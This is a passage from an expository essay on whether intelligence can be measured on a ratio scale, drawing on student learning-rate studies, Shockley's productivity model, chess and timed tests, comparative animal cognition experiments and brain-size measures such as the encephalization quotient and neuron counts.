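Starting level and learning rate both vary across students and skills. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, restate the results as numbers of attempts. A typical student began at about 65 per cent correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80 per cent. The table compares students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each ranking.

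| Students ranked by | Attempts needed, lower student | Attempts needed, higher student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 13 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 8 | 7 |

On these figures, students differ a great deal in what they know at the start and hardly at all in how fast they improve. But the table covers only the middle half of the students, whereas Wechsler compared people near the extremes. We can estimate learning rates at his extremes by assuming that the rates follow a bell curve. The average rate was 0.09 log-odds per attempt, and the middle half of the students spanned 0.018. The 2nd student in a thousand would then have a rate of about 0.05 and the 999th a rate of about 0.13, a ratio of 2.5, which is the same as Wechsler found for card sorting.

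Even this figure is probably too low, because when a student has made few attempts, the model pulls the estimate of that student's rate towards the average, which makes students look more alike. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the model's direct estimate of the spread, a standard deviation of about 0.025. With that estimate, the same calculation gives rates of about 0.016 and 0.164, a ratio of 10. Both calculations are rough because they combine typical values from different data sets, but they show how imprecisely the word "regularity" describes the variation in students' rates.

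Lee and colleagues also found that the spread of learning rates depends on which attempts the researcher includes. They obtained 26 of the 27 data sets and refitted the model to 20 of them, using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent, while the spread of starting levels fell by a median of 1.5 per cent.

They suggest several possible reasons without choosing between them. People usually improve quickly at first and more slowly later, so a straight line fitted to a long series of attempts is flatter than one fitted to a short series. Students also don't practise equally. Many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so the fast learners leave early and the long records come disproportionately from those who struggle. In one data set, 16 per cent of the records contained 80 per cent of the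 attempts.

Two other studies agree with the original finding. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, report strong support from a sample that Lee and colleagues put at over 15,000 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* covers more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course, where students' starting knowledge varied strongly but their learning rates hardly varied. These results make it unlikely that the original finding was due to chance, but a larger sample doesn't remove any bias in how researchers estimate the rate.

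The measure also leaves out some learning. Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that students usually receive instruction before the first practice question. A student who understands the lesson at once starts with a high score, and the model counts this as starting knowledge. Two students can therefore have the same learning rate even if one learned far more from the lesson and needed far fewer questions.

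The setting may also narrow the differences. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, all the data came from systems that give students active practice and immediate feedback. The Hechinger Report notes that the researchers did not study children with disabilities, so the sample omits many people who would widen the range. Although the findings are good evidence that well-designed practice helps most students at broadly similar rates, they only weakly support the claim that people differ little in their ability to learn.

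### Output as a product

Measures of achievement give much larger ratios. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley studied how much researchers published at research laboratories. According to AI Impacts, he found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.

Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper requires several different abilities. A researcher must find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, make use of criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist with any changes the journal asks for. A researcher who fails completely at any one of these publishes nothing, so Shockley multiplied the factors instead of adding them:

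output = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄ × F₅ × F₆ × F₇ × F₈

If the number of papers a researcher publishes is the product of eight factors, a researcher who is 50 per cent better than another on every factor would publish about 26 times as much. The advantage is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times, after two factors, 5.1 times after four, and 25.6 times after all eight.

This model fits well with Wechsler's view of genius. Suppose each of the eight factors has a ratio of 2.5 between the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand, the kind of ratio Wechsler used, and its logarithm follows a bell curve. If people ranked the same on every factor, the ratio for output would be 2.5⁸, or about 1,500. If the factors were unrelated, hardly anyone would be near the top on all eight, and the ratio would be only about 13. (The exponent is then the square root of 8, because the squares of independent spreads add up.) The range in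 output therefore depends heavily on how strongly the factors are correlated.

Shockley's model shows how small differences in ability can produce large differences in the number of papers researchers publish, but it doesn't show that this actually happens. Researchers who publish early get more money, assistants and time, which could produce a similar distribution even if everyone had the same abilities. Papers also differ in how much they contribute to science. AI Impacts cautions that large differences in performance may come from training or from skills unrelated to thinking.

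### Chess and hard problems

Chess offers a cleaner measure, because a game has a definite result. AI Impacts conservatively estimates that human ratings range from 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. The ratings have no true zero, but under the Elo formula a lead of 2,000 points means odds of 100,000 to 1. This figure comes from linking the two through players of intermediate strength and assuming that the formula holds at every step. Nobody has checked it by having a champion play a beginner hundreds of thousands of times.

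The time people take to solve a hard problem can vary almost as widely. Most solvers may finish within minutes while a few take hours. The logarithms of such times often come close to a bell curve, in which case statisticians call the times lognormal. In the version of this model that the Dutch psychometrician Wim van der Linden published in 2006, the logarithm of the time equals the time the item demands minus the person's speed, plus random variation. He kept speed separate from the ability to answer correctly. For problems that everyone solves in the end, we can simplify the model by using a single ability:

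typical time = e^(difficulty − ability)

The table gives typical times in minutes for two invented people.

| | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (ability 2) | 0.4 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Omar (ability 0) | 2.7 | 20 | 148 |

Omar takes 7.4 times as long as Maya on every problem, but the difference between their times grows from about two minutes to more than two hours. If some problems separate people more sharply than others, as in the two-parameter model, the ratio also varies from problem to problem. On a problem with a slope of 3, Omar would take about 400 times as long as Maya.

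A lognormal model can also show how Stephenson got such a large ratio from a timed test. Suppose Pia typically needs 10 seconds for an item and Ravi needs 25, and the logarithms of their times have a standard deviation of 0.5. Both take a 400-item test and score a point for each item they solve within the time limit.

| Time limit per item | Pia's score | Ravi's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 400 | 384 | 1.04 |
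| 18 seconds | 352 | 102 | 3.4 |
| 9 seconds | 167 | 8 | 20 |

The best applicants on Stephenson's test got through 400 questions in two hours, an average of 18 seconds per question. Pia is always 2.5 times as fast as Ravi, but by changing the time limit, the examiner can make her score almost the same as his or twenty times as high.

Longer tasks can also widen the range. AI Impacts estimates that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres but four times as fast over a mile. The same could happen in mental work, such as a twelve-step proof in which any mistake forces the solver to start again. Someone who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has a 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, chance of getting all twelve right in a row, so they need about 3.5 attempts on average. Someone who gets each step right 50 per cent of the time has a chance of 0.5¹², so they need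 an average of 4,096 attempts.

These two people differ by a factor of 1.8 on a single step and by a factor of about 1,160 on the whole proof. Both measures have a true zero, and both ratios are correct. The difference in intelligence is modest if intelligence means how reliably a person takes each step, and enormous if it means what the person can get done. We could not choose between these meanings by measuring the two people more precisely.

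## Giving the same tests to different species

Trials, errors and response times have a true zero for animals as well as for people, so an experimenter can give a monkey and a child the same task and compare their scores. But the monkey may fail even if it has the intelligence to succeed. It may be unable to see the difference between the objects or to grip them, or it may not want the reward, or it may misunderstand the task.

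### Ruling out other reasons for failure

For years rats did poorly on learning tasks that used visual objects. In 1974 Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave them smells to tell apart instead, and the rats learned about as well as monkeys do with objects. In *An Investigation of Oddity Concept Learning by Rats* (1998), Bailey and Thomas scented ping-pong balls with food flavourings. On each trial, two balls smelled alike and the correct choice was the third. Four rats worked through 60 such problems. All of them improved rapidly on the second and third trials of a problem, when they could use what they had just learned about the smells. On the first trial, only the general rule of picking the odd one could help, and only one rat had runs of correct choices that were better than chance, which it didn't sustain.

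Motivation is harder to deal with, because experimenters cannot make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat. The American psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a remedy called systematic variation. Macphail (1987) gives an example in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. If a species fails a task rewarded with food, the experimenter repeats the task at several levels of hunger. If the species fails at every level while another succeeds across a wide range of them, hunger is unlikely to explain the failure. The experimenter then varies reward size, stimulus brightness and so on in the same way. This takes so long that researchers have rarely done it.

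Rats and goldfish respond differently when a reward shrinks. In 1942 Leo Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets and then cut the reward to 16. The rats slowed until they ran more slowly than rats that had never received more than 16. In Bitterman's own work, goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to four kept swimming as fast as before, even though goldfish that had always received four worms swam more slowly. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, Bitterman (1975) treated such results as signs that the laws of learning may differ between species. He explained the difference by proposing that rats form expectations, which a small reward can disappoint, and that fish don't.

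He later found evidence against this explanation. Goldfish saw lines on coloured backgrounds, such as a horizontal line on red. Some then learned which colour brought food, and afterwards learned more quickly which line brought food if that line had earlier appeared on the rewarded colour. They must have linked the line with the colour, a kind of link Bitterman had thought fish couldn't form. Macphail adds that rats don't always slow down after a cut in reward either. For example, rats running down an alley don't slow down when the reward changes from a strong sugar solution to a weak one. So the goldfish's steady swimming may have depended on the reward and the task.

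### Macphail's null hypothesis

After surveying the experiments in 1982, the British psychologist Euan Macphail concluded from cases like this that nobody had yet shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, either in kind or in amount. He proposed that researchers start from the null hypothesis that there is no difference, and keep it until evidence contradicts it. He made an exception for humans, whose superiority he attributed to a device for acquiring language that no other species has. If he is right, a scale of vertebrate intelligence has only two positions, one for humans and one for all other vertebrates.

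Macphail used "intelligence" to mean a general capacity to solve problems with the help of experience. He excluded special skills, so a songbird that learns its song does not count as more intelligent than a bird that doesn't. He also argued that the field's history consists largely of researchers finding abilities in species that had failed earlier tests. Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, for instance, had stood on boxes to reach a banana, and in 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues reported that pigeons could do something similar. Critics objected that the two tasks were not equivalent, since the experimenters had first taught the pigeons to push a box and, separately, to climb on one. Macphail thought this objection reasonable but replied that only failure on a suitable version of the task would show that pigeons can't do what chimpanzees do.

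This sets a standard of proof that researchers may never be able to meet. Macphail conceded in 1985 that there is no finite list of conditions that might affect an animal's performance, so a defender of his hypothesis can always attribute a failure to a condition that nobody has varied. That is a good reason to be cautious about any single failure, but it is a weaker defence when the same species do worse on many unrelated tasks, because each failure would need a different explanation.

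Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from recent work on birds that species do differ in intelligence and that some of their behaviour requires more than learned associations. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, agree that species differ but doubt that any are smart in general. Many animals have exceptional skills in a single area. Ranking species by one task can also give odd results. Pigeons, baboons and children can all learn to pick out a set of identical items from a set of different ones. But in UC Santa Cruz's *Ed Wasserman, comparative psychologist*, Wasserman reports that if the right answer is the identical set on a red background and the different set on a blue one, pigeons and baboons still learn the task but four-year-old children can't.

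### Counting the trials needed to learn

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow found a way to measure how animals learn to learn. He showed rhesus monkeys two objects, one of which always had food under it, and after a few trials he replaced them with a new pair. A monkey can only guess on the first trial with a new pair, but that guess reveals where the food is, so it can choose correctly on the second. At first, Harlow's monkeys did barely better than chance on the second trial. After more than 300 pairs, they chose correctly nearly every time. Harlow called this acquired skill a learning set.

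Other researchers then compared how quickly second-trial scores rose in different species. In early charts, rhesus monkeys improved fastest, followed by squirrel monkeys, cats and rats. Wider testing undermined this apparent ranking of intelligence. Blue jays formed learning sets, and so did rats when Slotnick and Katz tested them with smells.

The number of trials an animal needs to learn a rule looks more like a ratio scale. In one such test, called abstracted oddity, the animal sees, say, two red objects that differ in shape and size, and a blue one, and has to choose the blue one. No two objects are identical, so the animal must work out which feature matters. In 1968 Paschal Strong, Philip Drash and Mary Hedges published results for monkeys, chimpanzees and several groups of people. The last column below converts the trial counts into a rate.

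| | Trials needed to learn | Multiple of the fastest humans | Rules learned per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 | 10.7 | 0.68 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 | 9.5 | 0.76 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 760 | 5.5 | 1.32 |
| Fastest human group | 138 | 1 | 7.25 |

Measured in trials, the children are 710 from the monkeys and 622 from the fastest humans, which would make the range among humans almost as wide as the gap between a monkey and a young child. Measured in rules per 1,000 trials, however, the gap between the children and the fastest humans is about nine times as large as the gap between the monkeys and the children. Reaction times raised the same problem, since a true zero doesn't tell us whether to compare times or speeds.

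The ratios depend on the experiment, though not on that choice. Thomas and Frost (1983) report that in Irwin Bernstein's earlier study of abstracted oddity, apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. Even the fastest monkey needed about 1.5 times as many trials as the slowest ape, while the chimpanzees and monkeys in the table differed by a factor of 1.1.

Changing the problem can affect how many trials learning takes more than changing the species does. In *Oddity learning in the squirrel monkey*, Noble and Thomas trained four monkeys on a simple oddity problem, and all of them learned it within 61 trials. Three of them then mastered a more complex version in a median of 800 trials, at least 13 times as many. That ratio is larger than the one between monkeys and the fastest humans in 1968.

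The order in which problems rank by difficulty may also differ between species. Noble and Thomas (1985) found such a difference between humans and squirrel monkeys, and considered colour vision as a reason, which is plausible because male squirrel monkeys are red-green colour-blind. If humans find one of two problems harder and monkeys find the other harder, the results fail the first requirement of conjoint measurement, and no single scale of difficulty fits both species.

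*Investigating cognitive abilities in animals* (Thomas, 1996) offers a scale that does not use trial counts. The scale sorts learning and reasoning into eight levels, from getting used to a repeated stimulus up to using logical relations between concepts. A species' score is the highest level it has reached. This score is ordinal, and it is provisional because a species that has failed at a level may yet succeed with better stimuli.

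### Larger comparisons

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tried to compare species on many abilities at once. They gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Its physical tasks cover space, quantity and cause, such as finding a reward after the experimenter has moved the cup that hides it. Its social tasks include following someone's gaze and learning a solution by watching. Children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68 per cent of the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 per cent and the two ape species scored about 35 per cent.

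Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for learning from others, and that these skills later let them pull ahead in other areas too. A single average score would have put the children ahead of the chimpanzees without showing that the whole lead came from the social tasks.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reject such comparisons because the children and apes differ in much more than species. The children grow up in homes, among people, while most of the apes live in institutions. The testers are human, so only the children are tested by a member of their own species. Jamie Russell and colleagues found in 2011 that chimpanzees from language research centres, which had grown up in close contact with people, did better on the battery's social tasks than other captive chimpanzees. Some of the 39-point gap between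 children and apes may therefore come from experience with humans, although nobody knows how much.

Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) used fewer kinds of test but a wider range of species. They tested 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, elephants, dogs and birds, on one or both of two self-control tasks. In the first, an animal repeatedly finds food under one cup, then watches the experimenter move it to another, and must resist returning to the first cup. In the second, it learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder and is then given a transparent one. It must still go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Species with larger brains tended to do better.

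These scores are percentages, so they can't measure any self-control beyond what a species needs to succeed on every trial. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens succeeded on all their cylinder trials, like the best of the great apes. This result isn't enough to conclude that ravens and apes have equal self-control, let alone equal intelligence. Previous experience with glass or plastic may also help an animal with the cylinder, whatever its self-control.

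Most laboratories have only a few animals from a few species. ManyPrimates, an international collaboration, pools animals from many sites and gives them all the same simple test. A primate watches an experimenter hide food under a cup and has to choose the right cup after a delay of up to 30 seconds. In 2022, the group reported results for 421 primates from 41 species. Apes did best on average, followed by African and Asian monkeys, then American monkeys and lemurs. Closely related species had similar scores. This is the best-supported ranking of primates on any single test, but the test measures short-term memory, and using the same procedure doesn't make the food equally attractive to every species.

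### Speed in pigeons, flies and a chimpanzee

Reaction-time tests need no language and use the same unit for every species, so they might seem better suited to comparisons between species. In 2000 Christopher Vickrey and Allen Neuringer tested whether Hick's law, which relates reaction time to the number of choices, holds for pigeons. The pigeons pecked at whichever light came on. Their reaction times obeyed the law, with a shallower slope than those of human volunteers. Jensen and others had proposed that a shallow slope indicates high intelligence in humans, and applying that proposal to both species would imply that the pigeons were more intelligent than the volunteers.

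We don't have to accept that conclusion, because the slope also depends on practice and on how naturally the response fits the stimulus. In 1959 J. A. Leonard asked people to press whichever key vibrated under their fingers, and their reaction times hardly rose as the number of choices increased. Pecking at a light is also a very natural response for a hungry pigeon, and experimenters usually train pigeons for thousands of trials. The slope may still be useful for comparing people who do the same task with similar practice. It is useless for comparing species until researchers have matched how natural the response is, and they have no unit for measuring that.

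Reaction times are also hard to compare across species because nerve signals have farther to travel in larger animals. At 50 metres a second, a signal covers five centimetres in one millisecond and two metres in 40 milliseconds. A small animal can therefore react sooner than a large one even if their brains take equally long to decide.

Flicker-fusion tests mostly avoid measuring limb movement. The flicker-fusion rate is the flash rate above which a flashing light looks steady. Researchers can train an animal to signal when the light looks steady, or they can record the response of its retina. The rates below are approximate because they rise with the brightness of the light.

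| | Flashes per second | Ratio to human |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Pigeon | 100 | 1.7 |
| Housefly | 250 | 4.2 |

This is a ratio scale, and by this measure a housefly's vision is about four times as fast as ours. In 2013 Kevin Healy and colleagues compared more than 30 vertebrate species and found that small animals with a fast metabolism tend to have the highest rates. Such animals have to catch or dodge things that move quickly. The rate measures how finely an eye divides time, and hardly anyone would treat it as a measure of intelligence.

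A young chimpanzee called Ayumu posed a more serious challenge to human superiority. In an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, five numerals appeared on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which had to be touched in the numerical order of the hidden numerals. When the numerals were visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students were both right about 80 per cent of the time. At 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look round the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu stayed near 80.

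Ayumu had practised for far longer than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that two people could match Ayumu's accuracy after extended practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that practised students could do better than him. Ayumu's performance also wasn't typical of chimpanzees, since his mother, Ai, did worse on the same task. So there is no good evidence that chimpanzees take in numerals faster than humans. Training on one task can raise a score a lot, as it did for the practised students and for S.F., who learned to repeat 79 digits.

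All these measures of speed have a true zero, but few people would agree that they rank species by intelligence. Among humans, reaction time correlates only moderately with test scores, even though everyone has the same kind of eyes, nerves and hands. Species differ in those things too, so intelligence probably explains even less of the difference in their reaction times.

### General factors within and between species

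A common scale would be more plausible if animals, like people, had a general factor. This could mean that individual chimpanzees who do well on one test tend to do well on others, or that species which do well on one test tend to do well on others. Either can be true without the other. Suppose one monkey solves 10 memory problems and 12 puzzles, and another solves 12 memory problems and 10 puzzles. One ape solves 20 memory problems and 22 puzzles, and another solves 22 memory problems and 20 puzzles. Within each species, the animal with the better memory is worse at puzzles, but the apes beat the monkeys at both.

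In *The Evolution of General Intelligence*, published online in 2016, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence on individuals and found a general factor in several species, with the best support in rodents and primates. Such a factor typically accounts for around 40 per cent of the variation in performance, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) put the figure for humans at about half.

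These percentages make animals look more like humans than they are, because animal batteries are shorter. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the share of variance that their first component accounts for is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first component of five unrelated tests accounts for 20 per cent of the variance. If the five tests correlate at 0.25, it accounts for 40 per cent. In a human battery of 14 tests, the tests must correlate at about 0.46 for the first component to account for 50 per cent. If they correlated at 0.25, it would account for only 30 per cent.

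Poirier and colleagues avoided this problem in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (2020) by averaging the correlations themselves. The mean of 555 correlations between pairs of tasks was 0.185, which they considered weak support for general intelligence in animals. But unreliable tests also lower correlations. In *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence* (2019), Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman studied 86 chimpanzees that had taken a version of the Primate Cognition Test Battery twice, about two and a half years apart. For about half of the 13 tasks, the correlation between the two scores was 0.24 or lower. Two tasks that unreliable would correlate at only about 0.24 even if they measured exactly the same ability, so a strong general factor could still produce an average of 0.185. However, the chimpanzees may have changed between the tests, so the tasks are probably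 more reliable than this suggests.

In Flaim and Blaisdell's study of pigeons, the results depended on which tests were included. They gave 22 birds, aged 1 to 18 years, tests of associative learning, memory, flexibility and choice reaction time. Scores on all four tests formed two clusters with no general factor, but when reaction time was left out, the other three tests loaded on one component. The reaction times included the movement of the peck, so they may have reflected the birds' bodies and ages as much as their minds. With so few birds, either result could change in another sample.

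Studies of great apes have had mixed results. Kaufman and colleagues found a general factor in the 86 chimpanzees, and after removing measurement error they estimated a correlation of 0.75 between their scores on this factor from the two occasions. However, a model with only that factor fitted the data poorly. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (Bohn, Völter and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 apes of four species that took six tests over a year and a half. Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* reports that individuals differed consistently, which suggests that an ape's abilities last. But Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence* reports that the apes' scores on different social tasks did not correlate at all.

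There is better support for a ranking of species, at least among primates. Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson (2006) collected experiments in which researchers had given two or more kinds of primate the same task. Some experiments counted trials or errors and others reported percentages, so the scores couldn't be averaged, and they used only the order of the primates on each task. They then tested how well a model that gave each genus a single ability explained these orders. Two genera that were never tested together could still be compared if both had been tested alongside the same others, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. Great apes ranked above monkeys and lemurs, and there was little sign that particular genera did especially well on particular kinds of task. This is evidence against Macphail, since it is hard to find a different failure of eyesight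 or motivation to explain the results on every task.

Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species without laboratory tests. They counted published reports of tool use, new behaviour, learning from others, deception and foraging for hidden food, and corrected the counts for how much each species had been studied. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and the resulting ranking agreed with laboratory results. Observers may be readier to see deception in an ape than in a lemur, which could produce part of the pattern. But that bias would not affect Deaner's experiments, so the agreement between the two methods is reassuring.

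In *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014) argue that primate species differ most on the abilities that best reflect this species-level factor. This factor need not be the same as the general factor in humans, which describes differences between individuals. Whatever makes one chimpanzee better than another at several tests may have little to do with what makes chimpanzees better than lemurs.

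### Measurement invariance

A ranking can survive some unfairness in the tests if there are many of them, but an estimate of how far apart two species are can't. For that, the tests need measurement invariance, which means that they measure the same thing in the same way in both species. A simple model of a test score shows what this involves:

score = starting level + loading × ability

The loading is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and the starting level is the score at zero on the ability scale. Suppose two species both have an ability of 5 and take three tasks.

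| | First species | Second species |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 20 + 8 × 5 = 60 | 20 + 8 × 5 = 60 |
| Task 2 | 30 + 8 × 5 = 70 | 10 + 8 × 5 = 50 |
| Task 3 | 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 | 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 |
| Average | 67 | 50 |

The first species seems ahead by 17 points although the two are equally able. On task 3, ability affects the scores less in the second species, perhaps because its members mostly guess. Researchers can detect this from how the tests correlate within each species. On task 2, the second species loses 20 points for some other reason, such as clumsy paws. This loss doesn't change any correlation, so two species can have the same correlations even when their scores aren't comparable. Researchers therefore have to check first that the same factors appear in both groups, then that the loadings match, and finally that the starting levels match.

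Kaufman and colleagues tried to make the first of these checks with Herrmann's 106 chimpanzees and 105 children. Their models did not converge, meaning the calculation never settled on an answer. They then made a cruder check of whether the test scores varied and correlated to the same extent in the two groups, and found that they did not. The mismatch came mostly from the social tasks, on which chimpanzees and children differed in how widely their scores spread. This doesn't prove that the battery measures different abilities in the two species, because about a hundred animals is a small sample for such models, and the factors Kaufman and colleagues had found in the 86 chimpanzees did not fully reappear even in the other 106. But without invariance, the equal scores of 68 per cent on the physical tasks do not show that chimpanzees and toddlers are equally intelligent about the physical world.

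In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022) gave 185 children and 55 chimpanzees the same tests of mental control, covering working memory, self-restraint and switching attention. Scores on different tasks were related in both species, but the data were not enough to determine whether one, two or three factors explained this.

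Identical procedures don't guarantee invariance. Flaim and Blaisdell point out that learning which picture brings a reward was unrelated to IQ in children, while equally simple tasks do reflect the general factor (g) in mice and birds. In people, harder versions, such as learning arbitrary pairs of words, correlate with g. The simple task may be trivial for a child but demanding for a mouse that has never seen anything like it. A fair comparison might therefore need different tasks for different species, chosen to be equally novel and complex for each.

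In *The Comparative Analysis of Intelligence*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2020) propose designing test batteries for comparison between species from the start. In their pigeon battery, each task targets one known mental process, has a close counterpart for humans and other primates, and depends on brain mechanisms that researchers have at least partly identified. The tasks must also separate individuals reliably. If laboratories used the same battery, they could pool their animals and reach samples large enough to test for invariance. They would still have to show that a task and its counterpart have matching loadings and starting levels, which is harder when the tasks differ.

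Even a battery that was invariant across chimpanzees and toddlers could not measure adult humans, because, as the blogger Cremieux observes, they would get everything right. Researchers would have to use vertical scaling to link it to tests for older children, and then link those to tests for adults. A small error in the size of the unit at each link would change the estimated distance between a chimpanzee and an adult human, and researchers could not check that distance directly because no single test would be informative for both.

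## Comparing species by their brains

Brain mass is easier to compare across species than behaviour. It has a true zero, and researchers can measure it in any vertebrate, even a dead one. It also doesn't depend on the animal's cooperation, whereas an animal can fail a behavioural test because it isn't hungry. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that no test of general ability comparable to an IQ test works across species. A measure of the brain could fill that gap if it ranked species sensibly and its units corresponded to amounts of intelligence.

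Brain mass alone gives an odd ranking. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and a fin whale's about five times as much. Dividing by body mass instead favours small animals, whose brains are large relative to their bodies. The brain makes up 1.86 per cent of a man's body mass, 0.4 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 10 per cent of a shrew's, according to *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*. Carleton University's *brawn over brains* adds that mice are about equal to us by this measure.

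### The encephalization quotient

The American psychologist Harry Jerison compared each animal's brain with the brain expected for a mammal of its size. The result is the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams, and the denominator is the expected brain mass. Because of the exponent, a mammal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain only four times as heavy. The idea is that an animal needs the expected amount of brain to run its body and can use any surplus for thinking. The table applies the formula to round figures for three species.

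| | Body | Brain | Expected brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 20 g | 0.4 g | 0.88 g | 0.45 |
| Chimpanzee | 50,000 g | 400 g | 163 g | 2.5 |
| Human | 60,000 g | 1,400 g | 184 g | 7.6 |

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* rounds these quotients to 0.5 for a mouse, 2.5 for a chimpanzee and 7.5 for a human. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger as a ratio, since a chimpanzee has five times the EQ of a mouse and a human has only three times the EQ of a chimpanzee. The gap between chimpanzee and human is larger as a difference, at 5 units compared with 2. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, didn't know which comparison to use.

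As with reaction times, a true zero doesn't settle the question, and even the comparison of ratios depends on the formula. Some biologists use an exponent of 3/4 instead of 2/3. With the masses in the table, that reduces the ratio between chimpanzee and mouse from 5.4 to 2.8 and leaves the ratio between human and chimpanzee at about 3.1. The human's lead over the chimpanzee is then larger than the chimpanzee's lead over the mouse by ratios too.

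The EQ became popular partly because it puts humans clearly first, but it does less well with other species. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins and up to 4.8 for monkeys, well above the chimpanzee's 2.5. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) puts the African elephant's EQ at only 1.3, about the same as that of a walrus, a camel or a squirrel. A 6.8-tonne minke whale with a 2.7-kilogram brain has an EQ of about 0.6, close to a mouse's.

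Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than gorillas, although gorillas do better on tests of general ability. This mismatch arises partly because the EQ is a ratio. A 3-kilogram capuchin with a 70-gram brain has 2.8 times the 25 grams expected for its body size, while a 125-kilogram gorilla with a 500-gram brain has only 1.7 times the 300 grams expected. If we subtract instead of dividing, the capuchin has a surplus of 45 grams and the gorilla has 200. But subtraction also gives the elephant a surplus of more than a kilogram, nearly as much as a human's.

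A change in body mass can also alter the EQ without any change in the brain. By the formula, a person's EQ would drop from 7.6 to 5.8 if their weight rose from 60 to 90 kilograms. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that the brains of carnivores have lagged behind evolutionary changes in their body size, so a high EQ may show only that a species' body has recently shrunk.

### Does a bigger brain predict better performance?

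Robert Deaner and colleagues had ranked primates by their results in many experiments. In 2007, they compared eight measures of brain size to see which best predicted that ranking. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that whole-brain size predicted the ranking well, and that the size of the neocortex, the outer layer often regarded as the thinking part, was no better. Measures that corrected for body size predicted it poorly. Changing the statistical assumptions made no difference. A later review, *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, also finds that absolute brain size, or neocortex size relative to the rest of the brain, predicts primate performance better than brain size corrected for body size.

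Deaner's explanation is that larger primates tend to be more intelligent, perhaps because they live longer and have more time to benefit from learning. Correcting for body size would then remove some of the difference that researchers want to measure. It also leaves little to study, since body size accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want*.

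Deaner thought that larger bodies probably need some extra brain tissue to handle more nerve signals, but he acknowledged that the study had too few species to settle the question. Elephants and whales are also a problem for absolute brain size as a measure of intelligence, since few people believe they are more intelligent than humans despite their larger brains. Among primates, brain size doesn't seem to be the only thing that matters either. Fernandes (2020) found that general intelligence has changed more readily in primate evolution than the volume of the brain or neocortex, and suggested that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, deserves more attention.

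### Counting neurons

The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons matters more than the mass of the brain. To count them, she and Roberto Lent developed a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers cut a brain into pieces and grind each piece in detergent until only the cells' nuclei remain intact. They shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, count the nuclei in a few small samples and scale the count up to the full volume. They use an antibody that marks the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells are neurons.

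With this method, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebral cortex has about twice the mass of ours but only a third as many neurons.

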